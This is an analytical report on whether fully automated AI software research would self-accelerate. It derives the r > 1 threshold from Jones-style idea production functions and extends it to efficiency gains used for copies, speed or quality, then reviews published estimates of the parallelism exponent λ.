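# How parallel research and the use of efficiency gains set the condition for self-accelerating AI software progress

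## The feedback loop and the basic condition

AI software is everything besides hardware that makes an AI system better, including the neural network's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning, and the code that lets a model use tools. So far, people have directed the research that improves this software, with growing help from AI systems. A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over that research entirely and progress keeps speeding up, even without more computer chips.

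Whether AI software progress accelerates depends on how fast better software adds to the research workforce compared with how fast the remaining research gets harder. The statistician I. J. Good gave this feedback loop its classic form in 1965, when he argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion if each new improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

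### The loop with compute fixed

The loop starts once AI systems can do every task in AI software research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, call such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. A developer runs many copies of its AI researcher on a fixed stock of chips. When the copies find a better algorithm, the same chips can do more research, so the workforce grows without new hardware. The larger workforce then searches for the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better computer chips powering better tools for designing chips.

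Keeping the stock of chips constant is a deliberate simplification. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often pointed out that designing and manufacturing hardware is slow, but this objection does not apply to a loop that accelerates through software alone. In practice developers would keep buying chips, so the assumption is conservative in this respect.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start, because training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the compute needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. But they caution that the first AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few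 thousand people. The initial size of the workforce doesn't determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

### The idea production function

Efficiency (A) is the amount of AI research work that a fixed stock of compute can do. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, so they use proxies such as the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

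An idea production function relates the growth of A to the research that goes into it. The version in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* comes from the growth economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises in a given period, such as a year. E is research effort at a given moment, such as the number of researchers at work. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

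The difficulty exponent β describes how much harder improvement gets as A rises. If A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, to about 71% of its old value when β is 0.5 and to half when β is 1.

The parallelism exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so at λ = 1 twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

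The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, combine the two exponents. At constant research effort, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β, so keeping that rate steady requires effort to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r). For every doubling of efficiency, effort must grow by about 41% if r is 2 and fourfold if r is 0.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) expresses r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort when both grow exponentially in equilibrium. Equivalently, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

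Eth and Davidson give theoretical reasons for a formula of this shape. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so steady progress needs growing effort. Each idea also tends to improve software by some proportion, so it is natural to measure progress as exponential growth. They also point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for several decades by a regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They call most of this evidence speculative or indirect, and list the formula among the more plausible places where a mistake could overturn their analysis.

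The equation is a reasonable working tool, but the statistical evidence for it is thin, with one decent test in software. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort affects progress at all. It did for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records (p ≈ 0.004), though they could not rule out that people put more effort into the program because progress looked promising. For productivity in the whole US economy, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no influence.

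### When growth accelerates

Up to this point E could be anything. Automation ties it to A. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute c, then research effort is that compute multiplied by the work each unit of it can do, E = cA. Putting this into the production function takes two lines:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, so software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. Since β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1.

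Software progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency adds enough research effort to make the next doubling faster. Completing the next doubling in the same time requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort. Doubled efficiency allows twice as many AI copies to run, which exactly doubles the effort. That is more than 2^(1/r) precisely when r is above 1.

Neither θ nor c appears in the condition. A developer with ten times the chips follows the same trajectory faster, but the extra chips cannot make progress self-accelerating if it would otherwise fizzle out.

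The same equation gives the length of successive doublings. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. This factor equals 2^(λ(1/r−1)), so r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, and λ affects how sharply their length changes. When λ exceeds β, the doubling times shrink as a geometric series with a finite sum, so in the equation A becomes infinite after a time of 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. With λ − β = 0.25 and an initial rate that would, if constant, double efficiency every six months, that time is just under three years.

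No real system reaches infinity, because hardware limits how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore make r shrink with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. The formula gives an infinite result because it is applied outside the range where it holds, but the acceleration it predicts before that point is worth taking seriously.

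Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of A rises with A while inputs from outside the loop stay fixed. This condition applies at a point in time, so a loop can meet it today and fail it later, producing a temporary spurt.

### Counting papers

Eth and Davidson use a toy model without exponents to illustrate the condition. They imagine artificial general intelligences (AGIs), each of which can do all of software research and writes one paper a month. Once the AGIs have written enough papers, their efficiency doubles, and the same hardware can run twice as many AGIs.

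In one version, the first doubling takes 2 papers and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before. In the other, each later doubling takes only 1.5 times as many as the one before.

| Doubling | AGIs at work | Papers needed (need triples) | Months | Papers needed (need grows 1.5-fold) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

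The workforce doubles on every row in both versions. When the need triples on each row, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. When the need grows 1.5-fold, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. If the need exactly doubled, every doubling would take 2 months.

The exponents follow from these numbers. Twice as many AGIs write twice as many papers, so λ is 1, and the number of papers needed per doubling grows by a factor of 2^β from one doubling to the next. If that number triples, β ≈ 1.58 and r ≈ 0.63; if it grows by half, β ≈ 0.58 and r ≈ 1.71. Research gets harder in both cases, but an explosion requires only that the difficulty grow more slowly than the workforce.

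Software progress that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates of r for real AI software lie on both sides of 1, with very wide uncertainty.

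They say that the toy model ignores improvements in capability, because its AGIs get cheaper to run but never get better at research. It also has no crowding, so a thousand AGIs write a thousand times as many papers as one. Eth and Davidson make the same simplification in their growth curves for different values of r, treating ten people working for one month as equal to one person working for ten months, and call it unrealistic in a note. Including crowding would pull all their curves towards the constant-growth case.

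### What E = cA takes for granted

The step from the general production function to the threshold of 1 depends entirely on the substitution E = cA, which combines several assumptions.

The simple substitution turns every gain in efficiency into extra copies, one for one. That is right if a gain halves the compute needed to run a model and the developer then runs twice as many copies. But many software advances reduce the compute needed for training instead, and a developer may use the saving to train a stronger model. A developer may also use gains in running efficiency to make each copy think faster. Eth and Davidson observe that developers tend to be more excited by better models than by cheaper versions of old ones, so the substitution describes the less popular use of the gains. The data have a related problem. Epoch AI warns that its computer vision figures measure training efficiency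 and its reinforcement learning figures measure how much data a system needs, neither of which is quite the A in the equation.

Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson, deal with this through their choice of units. They count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. E = cA then holds more or less by definition, but the difficulty moves to measuring r, which now requires estimating how many copies a smarter model is worth.

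This substitution also treats all copies as alike, so a large enough number of them can make up for lower quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes this assumption. The benchmark model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper calls this implausible. A value of λ below 1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because E^λ still grows without limit and enough students would still do better research than Radford. The paper instead treats capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, separately from efficiency on the tasks it has already automated.

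Finally, the simple model assumes that labour is the only input. Epoch AI cautions that experiments probably matter a lot too, and that if software progress does not make them much cheaper, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

### The same condition in other notations

The main papers write this differently, and some of the differences are substantive. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Their output is the absolute improvement in A per unit of time, written Ȧ, so in the Jones case Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β), where L is research labour. The direct elasticity of Ȧ to A is 1 − β. If labour grows in proportion to A, the loop adds λ, and the total, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. They avoid assuming constant exponents because they argue that nobody understands well how human and AI researchers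 combine, and that the elasticity may be measurable without that knowledge.

| Work | Level of software | Research effort | Returns to research effort | Progress accelerates when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A, research hours from a given amount of computation | E | r = λ/β | r > 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | A, efficiency in the field under study | I | r = λ/β | r > 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | "software", in units of extra copies | cumulative R&D work | r, software doublings per doubling of cumulative work | r > 1 |
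| Davidson and Houlden | S, in units of extra copies | R, from labour L and compute C | r = λα/β | r > 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A, inverse of the training compute for a given capability | L, or R for all inputs together | λ/β in the Jones case | total elasticity of Ȧ to A > 1 |

Many growth economists write the exponent on A as φ. In that notation, β is 1 − φ. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, R_AI, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R_AI is below 1, the effect of each improvement weakens from cycle to cycle. If several developers share improvements, the field can amplify itself in this model even when no single developer does.

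Davidson and Houlden's r is the most likely source of confusion because it multiplies λ/β by α, the weight of labour, as opposed to compute for experiments, in producing software progress. Their median values are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, which give r = 1.2. The definition r = λ/β, which leaves out α, gives 2.4 from the same exponents.

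## One condition for copies, speed and quality

The threshold r > 1 covers only efficiency gains that are used to run extra copies. Gains in speed or quality affect research differently, because only extra copies get in each other's way. One formula can cover all three if each has its own exponent.

Many published derivations of the threshold consider only the number of AI copies, including those in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers multiply but never get smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since a developer could also work on making its AI more intelligent.

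### Why speed has an exponent of 1

If a team of N researchers could run their whole project at double speed, including their thinking, their messages to one another and their experiments, they would make progress exactly twice as fast. They would duplicate no more work than before, because the team would still have N members who see the same results in the same order.

To put this in symbols, let τ be time as the researchers experience it and s their speed, so that one calendar year contains s years of τ. On the researchers' own clock the production function has not changed:

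growth rate of A per unit of τ = θ · A^(−β) · N^λ

Converting to calendar time multiplies it by s:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · N^λ · s

The number of researchers has exponent λ and their speed s has exponent 1. These exponents hold even if s changes from month to month, because the conversion between the two clocks applies at every instant.

The same argument gives a reason to doubt any λ above 1. A researcher who thinks twice as fast can do the work of two ordinary researchers by alternating between their tasks, and can also apply what they learn from one task to the other. So two copies should not achieve more than one copy running at double speed.

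Davidson and Houlden use these two exponents when they estimate the first jump in progress after full automation. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. At their λ of 0.6, the extra copies alone would speed up research by 30^0.6, or 7.7, and the extra speed by 30. They then take the square root of both factors, because labour has a weight of only 0.5 in their model. That leaves 2.8 for copies and 5.5 for speed. (The paper prints the exponent for copies as α^λ, but the figure of 2.8 matches α times λ.)

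Faster thinking can achieve an exponent of at most 1, because the argument assumes that experiments speed up too. A model that thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for a training run on the same chips. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some of an experiment's computations must wait for earlier ones. More compute lets a developer run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

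### Counting quality as speed

Unlike the number of copies or their speed, intelligence has no natural unit. The simplest convention is to measure a smarter model's quality by how much the old model would have to be sped up to help research equally. If a new model advances research as much as running the old one 1.5 times as fast, its quality factor is 1.5. Quality then has an exponent of 1 by definition, but the factor is hard to measure.

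Speed and quality gains also convert into copy-equivalents, the increase in parallel copies that would speed up research by the same amount. Doubling the number of copies multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, so matching a speed-up of x takes x^(1/λ) times as many copies. At λ = 0.6, thinking twice as fast is equivalent to having about 3.2 times as many copies, and a quality gain equivalent to four times as many copies speeds up research by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3.

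The conversion is less certain for quality than for speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* derives its threshold for capability gains by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which it calls "potentially questionable". This assumption may be too pessimistic. If more researchers cannot make up for lower quality, as the Radford example suggests, a smarter model adds more to research than the assumption implies.

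### The general condition

Suppose that each doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of copies by 2^n, their speed by 2^v and the value of each copy's work by 2^q. Copies, speed and quality then grow as A^n, A^v and A^q. Substituting them into the production function gives

growth rate of A = K · A^(−β) · A^(λn) · A^v · A^q = K · A^(λn + v + q − β)

where K collects the constants, including the number and speed of the copies at the start. The growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates, when

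**λn + v + q > β**

The left side is the extra research that a doubling of efficiency makes possible, and the right side is the extra difficulty that comes with it. Because r = λ/β, the same condition in terms of r is

**r > λ / (λn + v + q)**

The expression on the right is the required r. If all efficiency gains are used to run more copies, n is 1, v and q are 0, and the required r is 1.

A head start, like extra chips, does not affect whether the condition holds. Davidson and Houlden give their first AI researchers thirtyfold advantages in number and speed, but these only make K larger. For each doubling to take less time than the last, the number, speed or quality of the copies must keep rising as efficiency rises.

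*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most similar published condition. In its model, the work that AI systems get from a unit of compute on automated tasks grows as A^η, and one condition for an explosion is λη > β, where η corresponds to n. Research is never fully automated in that model, so an explosion also requires the share of tasks that only humans can do to shrink fast enough.

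Cunningham and colleagues multiply the returns to research effort, r (λ/β in the simple case), by the response of research effort to AI capabilities and the response of capabilities to efficiency, A. Their threshold is met when the product exceeds 1. Multiplied together, the two responses give the number of times copy-equivalents double when A doubles, which is n + (v + q)/λ, so r must exceed 1 divided by that number. If each doubling of A is worth two doublings of copies, r needs to exceed only 0.5.

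### What the uses of efficiency require

The next table applies the formula at λ = 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's median. Its entries are original calculations, not published estimates, and they don't show which row is realistic.

| What a doubling of efficiency does | n | v | q | λn + v + q | Required r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the copies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Raises copies and speed by √2 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
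| Doubles the speed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Raises copies by √2 and nothing else | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Improves quality by as much as two doublings of copies | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With r at 0.8, software progress would slow down if all the efficiency gains went into copies, but accelerate if half of them went into speed. A developer free to choose would favour speed and quality, as far as the technology allows.

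The required r in the rows for speed depends on λ. For speed alone it equals λ, so at λ = 0.4 it would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The other rows do not depend on λ, because they count gains in copies, and r already includes the parallelism penalty that reduces the value of copies. The quality row would also depend on λ if the evidence were a speed-up of 2.3 instead of a number of copies.

In the row with a required r of 2, the number of copies grows only as the square root of A. This could happen if A measures training efficiency and runtime efficiency improves more slowly. The higher threshold doesn't mean research has become less productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the level of technology has no natural units, so data can fix the exponents only up to a common scale. If runtime efficiency doubles once for every two doublings of training efficiency,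 an r of 1.4 measured on training efficiency equals an r of 0.7 measured on runtime efficiency. Both are 70% of the required value, which is 2 for training efficiency and 1 for runtime efficiency.

Davidson and Houlden measure software in copy-equivalents, so gains in speed and quality raise their r and the threshold stays at 1. At λ = 0.6, a doubling of speed counts as 1.67 doublings of their software. Comparing an r that already includes this effect with the lower threshold of 0.6 would count the benefit of speed twice.

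### Why the parallelism penalty can cancel

Nobody observes λ and β directly. Researchers observe how fast efficiency grew, g_A, and how fast the research workforce grew, g_E. If A grew at a constant rate, the expanding workforce must have exactly offset the rising difficulty:

β · g_A = λ · g_E, and so r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this result. It puts efficiency growth at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff growth at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, without needing an estimate of λ.

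The result still accounts for the penalty for duplicated work. Human researchers duplicated each other's work throughout the period, so the recorded gains already reflect that loss. If all efficiency gains are used to run more AI copies, the number of copies grows as fast as A. If those copies also duplicate each other's work as much as human researchers did, progress accelerates provided that efficiency used to grow faster than the workforce. λ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the required r.

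An r estimated from headcount data already includes the penalty for crowding, so multiplying it by λ counts the penalty twice. The result is λ²/β instead of λ/β. With an r of 1.4 and a λ of 0.6, this mistake gives 0.84, which would imply that progress fizzles. Those values of r and λ imply a β of 0.43. When efficiency doubles, the doubled copies speed research up by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the extra difficulty slows it by a factor of 2^0.43, or 1.35. Research ends up about 13% faster, so progress accelerates.

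Although λ drops out of the threshold, it still affects how quickly progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages estimates from three subfields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and if the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with the argument about speed, so the 17-month estimate is less reliable than the conclusion that r is above 1.

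### Holding r fixed or holding β fixed

Once some of the gains go into speed or quality, λ no longer cancels, and its effect depends on what else stays constant when it changes.

If the measured r is right, β must change whenever λ does. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, makes this adjustment explicitly. It takes returns of 1.25 for software from earlier studies, assumes λ = 0.4, and calculates a difficulty exponent of 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. Davidson and Houlden make it implicitly by drawing random values of r and λ independently in their simulations, so a higher λ comes with a higher β. They do this because their best evidence, the growth of outputs relative to inputs, is about r.

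If r is 1.4, a λ of 1 implies a β of 0.71, and a λ of 0.4 implies a β of 0.29. So at a given r, a heavier parallelism penalty implies that research gets harder more slowly. If crowding wasted much of the growth in the workforce and efficiency still rose as fast as it did, ideas can't have become much harder to find. Speed and quality avoid the crowding but still benefit from research getting harder slowly, so they count for more.

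If β instead stays fixed at 0.5, cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers r from 1.4 to 0.8, and a loop that runs on copies alone goes from accelerating to slowing down.

The next table, also calculated for this report, shows both cases. Its last three columns give (λn + v + q)/β, and progress accelerates where this value is above 1.

| Held fixed | λ | β | r | All to copies | Even split | All to speed |
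|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.4 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| r = 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 3.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |

Both calculations are correct, but they suit different cases. Holding r fixed makes sense for someone who has data on past growth but doesn't know how badly human researchers crowded one another. Someone who suspects that AI copies will crowd one another more or less than humans did can instead hold β fixed. The remaining research is equally difficult whoever does it, so a change in the workforce should change λ but not β.

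Giving humans and AI systems separate exponents puts both questions into one formula. Past data give r = λ_human/β, while the future loop depends on λ_AI, so

required r = λ_human / (λ_AI · n + v + q)

If all gains become copies, and λ is 0.7 for humans and 0.4 for AI copies, the required r rises from 1 to 1.75, so a measured r of 1.4 falls short. If λ is the same for both, the required r for copies is 1, regardless of the value of λ. If all gains go into speed, the required r equals λ_human, so stronger diminishing returns to parallel research among humans in the past lower the required r. Diminishing returns to parallel research can therefore raise the required r, lower it or leave it at 1, and measuring r alone is not enough to determine which case applies.

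### Growth that is not steady

Recovering r from two growth rates works only if efficiency grew at a constant exponential rate. If the growth rate of A was itself rising by a proportion h each year, the full relation is

r = g_A / g_E + h / (β · g_E)

With growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86 and a β of 0.5, the simple ratio is 1.07. The true r would be about 1.30 if efficiency growth was speeding up by 10% a year, and about 0.84 if it was slowing by 10% a year. A modest drift is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold, and it could easily go unnoticed in a few years of noisy data. The correction also depends on β, so the separate exponents matter even when every efficiency gain is used to run more copies.

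Steady growth is a poor assumption for AI research, because laboratories began hiring much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and efficiency growth takes time to catch up with a faster-growing workforce. With the same figures, efficiency growth would close half of the remaining gap in about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also acknowledges that its ratio combines staff figures that run largely from late 2022 with main efficiency figures that run from April 2024 to November 2025.

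The method also assumes that AI did little of the research in the period it covers, so that headcount is a fair measure of research effort. As AI does more of the work, research effort grows faster than headcount, and dividing by headcount growth overestimates r.

### A limit on useful copies

All of this treats λ as constant, so doubling the number of copies helps by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion. Trammell finds this implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to follow others. He proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the "parallelization technology" that lets people or AI systems divide, coordinate and recombine the work.

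If that technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, r > 1 remains the right test. If it improves more slowly but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So r > 1 is still necessary for an explosion driven by copies, but no longer sufficient.

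A ceiling of this kind makes speed and quality more important. When it binds completely, an extra copy adds nothing, so λ is effectively zero and the general condition becomes v + q > β. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the time each round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. If that time stays fixed, capabilities cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each round adds. A loop that grows only by adding copies therefore needs some other way to shorten its rounds.

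## How strongly parallel research is penalised

Published values of λ for AI research range from 0.2 to above 1, and most are guesses. The exponent cancels out of the condition for acceleration if and only if all efficiency gains become extra copies and those copies crowd one another as much as human researchers did.

### Why extra researchers add less and less

A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. Doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the progress. Trammell points out that two teams could do identical work, and a second copy of a paper or blueprint adds almost nothing because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time.

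Researchers often duplicate work because they can't see what others are about to find. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research in an era of AI agents, warns that separate efforts "risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel". It advises researchers to work out which tools and ideas will arrive anyway, and to work on harder, longer-term problems instead.

Parallel research still wastes some effort even if no two teams try the same approach. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) examines how different schedules trade money for time in projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Suppose each approach takes a month to test and has a 1% chance of working. One team testing them one at a time needs 100 months on average to find one that works. Ten teams working in parallel need about 10.5 months, a hundred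 about 1.6, and a thousand almost exactly one.

The first tenfold increase in teams therefore speeds up the project 9.6-fold, the next 6.6-fold and the last only 1.6-fold. The thousand teams run about a thousand tests to get an answer that a single team would find in about a hundred. No test is repeated, but most turn out to be unnecessary. However many teams there are, getting an answer takes at least a month.

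Large teams also have to coordinate. Trammell writes that a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and integrate their work. In human laboratories, reviewing, planning and training new staff often take researchers away from research.

Some steps must also wait for others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a Manhattan Project for AGI could succeed, notes that money speeds up a project more easily when researchers can work on several sub-problems at once. If each sub-problem depends on the solution to the one before, extra staff have little to do. A sub-problem that inherently takes a long time, such as one that requires training in the physical world in real time, limits the speed of the whole project.

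A developer can't avoid the penalty on parallel research by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many, however many chips it has. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each reduced to a single bit. The model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose a few experiments, and they choose better after seeing the results of earlier ones.

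In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how steps that must run in sequence limit the speedup from adding processors. If a share σ of a program is sequential, p processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(σ + (1 − σ)/p). Vivek Kale's *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a program that is 99% parallel, which runs only about 50 times as fast on 100 processors as on one.

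The next table applies the same formula to a research project in which 1% of the work is sequential. The last column gives the λ one would measure by adding a few more researchers at that size.

| Researchers | Speed-up over one researcher | λ at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 |

Real research is probably less rigid than this, because Amdahl's law describes a fixed task, whereas a larger workforce can take on problems that a small one would have ignored. But the table shows that an exponent measured on a small team could easily be misleading for a large one.

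### From Jones's exponent to estimates

Charles Jones included this penalty in his 1995 model of economic growth. Earlier models had made the flow of new ideas proportional to the number of researchers, but Jones raised that number to a power λ, greater than 0 and at most 1, to allow for duplication and overlap. This single exponent represents every cause of the penalty, although the losses from duplication, coordination and work that must be done in sequence may not grow at the same rate as researchers are added.

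Economists can estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth, so they often assume a value for λ and calculate the matching β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did this with λ = 1 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of how much research it takes to sustain progress in different fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws on that work but uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a ratio of about 0.31. With λ = 1, the same ratio would require a β of 3.2.

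Both pairs of values fit the same steady growth, but they give different forecasts if the workforce suddenly expands. A tenfold increase in researchers would at first speed up progress tenfold if λ = 1, but only 5.6-fold if λ = 0.75.

To measure λ separately, economists need a period in which the research workforce changed abruptly, because progress responds to new researchers at once, by an amount that depends on λ, while the extra difficulty builds up only as A rises. Data on AI software are poorly suited to this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* had only average rates of software progress and assumed that progress was steady, which removes most of the variation that could be used to estimate λ.

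Estimates for three subfields of AI average 1.40, which implies no penalty at all, but the count of researchers is unreliable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the underlying study counts authors who have published in a given field. If the field is drawn too narrowly, the count omits people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also drove progress. If the number of people omitted grows at a different rate from the number counted, the estimate is wrong even if the data are otherwise perfect.

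### The values forecasters use

Forecasters have mostly relied on their judgement. Tom Davidson used 0.7 in his 2023 model of AI takeoff, the transition from AI that can do some human work to AI far more capable than people. He has also given a median of about 0.4, but said there is very little evidence to pin the number down. He added that the economist Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, sees some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in their 2025 paper, noting that some work can't be sped up by adding more people.

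Davidson and Houlden allow for a lot of uncertainty by drawing the product of λ and the labour share α from a range of 0.15 to 0.6 in their simulations. At their α of 0.5, this corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2, and the argument about speed rules out the highest of these values.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to test such values of λ against intuition. Because speed has an exponent of 1, any number of parallel researchers is equivalent to fewer researchers who think faster. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would make as much progress as one of them running at 1,000^0.4, or 16 times, normal speed. Greenblatt found this implausible, and he found a λ of 0.2 even less believable because the single researcher would need only four times normal speed.

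He thought it very slightly plausible that OpenAI's best researcher, running at 16 times normal speed, could compete with the whole company. But that comparison mixes skill with speed, and λ concerns only the number of equally skilled people.

The same exponent, 0.4, gives a reasonable answer over a narrower range. It implies that a thousand researchers get as much done as a hundred working at 2.5 times normal speed, which Greenblatt accepted. He put 0.4 at perhaps the 15th percentile of his estimates for the comparison with a single researcher, but called it plausible for changes in staff numbers around a laboratory's present size, where his median was about 0.55.

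The table applies Greenblatt's two comparisons to each value. The last column shows the immediate speed-up from a workforce 10,000 times as large, if λ stays constant and nothing else limits research. Such an increase is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, while leading developers now employ thousands.

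| λ | Who uses it | 1,000 researchers equal one at | 1,000 researchers equal 100 at | Speed-up from 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Besiroglu's low value, as reported by Davidson | 4× speed | 1.6× speed | 6 |
| 0.4 | Davidson's revised median | 16× speed | 2.5× speed | 40 |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's median | 45× speed | 3.5× speed | 160 |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | 63× speed | 4× speed | 250 |
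| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | 126× speed | 5× speed | 630 |

Using a λ of 0.7 instead of 0.4 changes the first jump in progress by a factor of about 16. A reader who thinks a thousand people at a laboratory are worth more than one colleague who thinks 126 times as fast as normal should use a λ above 0.7 for that comparison. But few people have good intuitions about such a fast colleague, so the test is better at ruling out low values than at choosing between higher ones.

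Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Greenblatt meant only the disadvantage of parallel labour compared with faster labour. He suspected that Davidson's 0.4 also included the effect of limited compute for experiments, and Davidson wasn't sure whether it did. Davidson and Houlden account for limited compute separately by multiplying λ by α, which gives 0.3 at their median values. If λ already includes the effect of limited compute, multiplying it by α counts that effect twice.

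### An exponent that changes with scale

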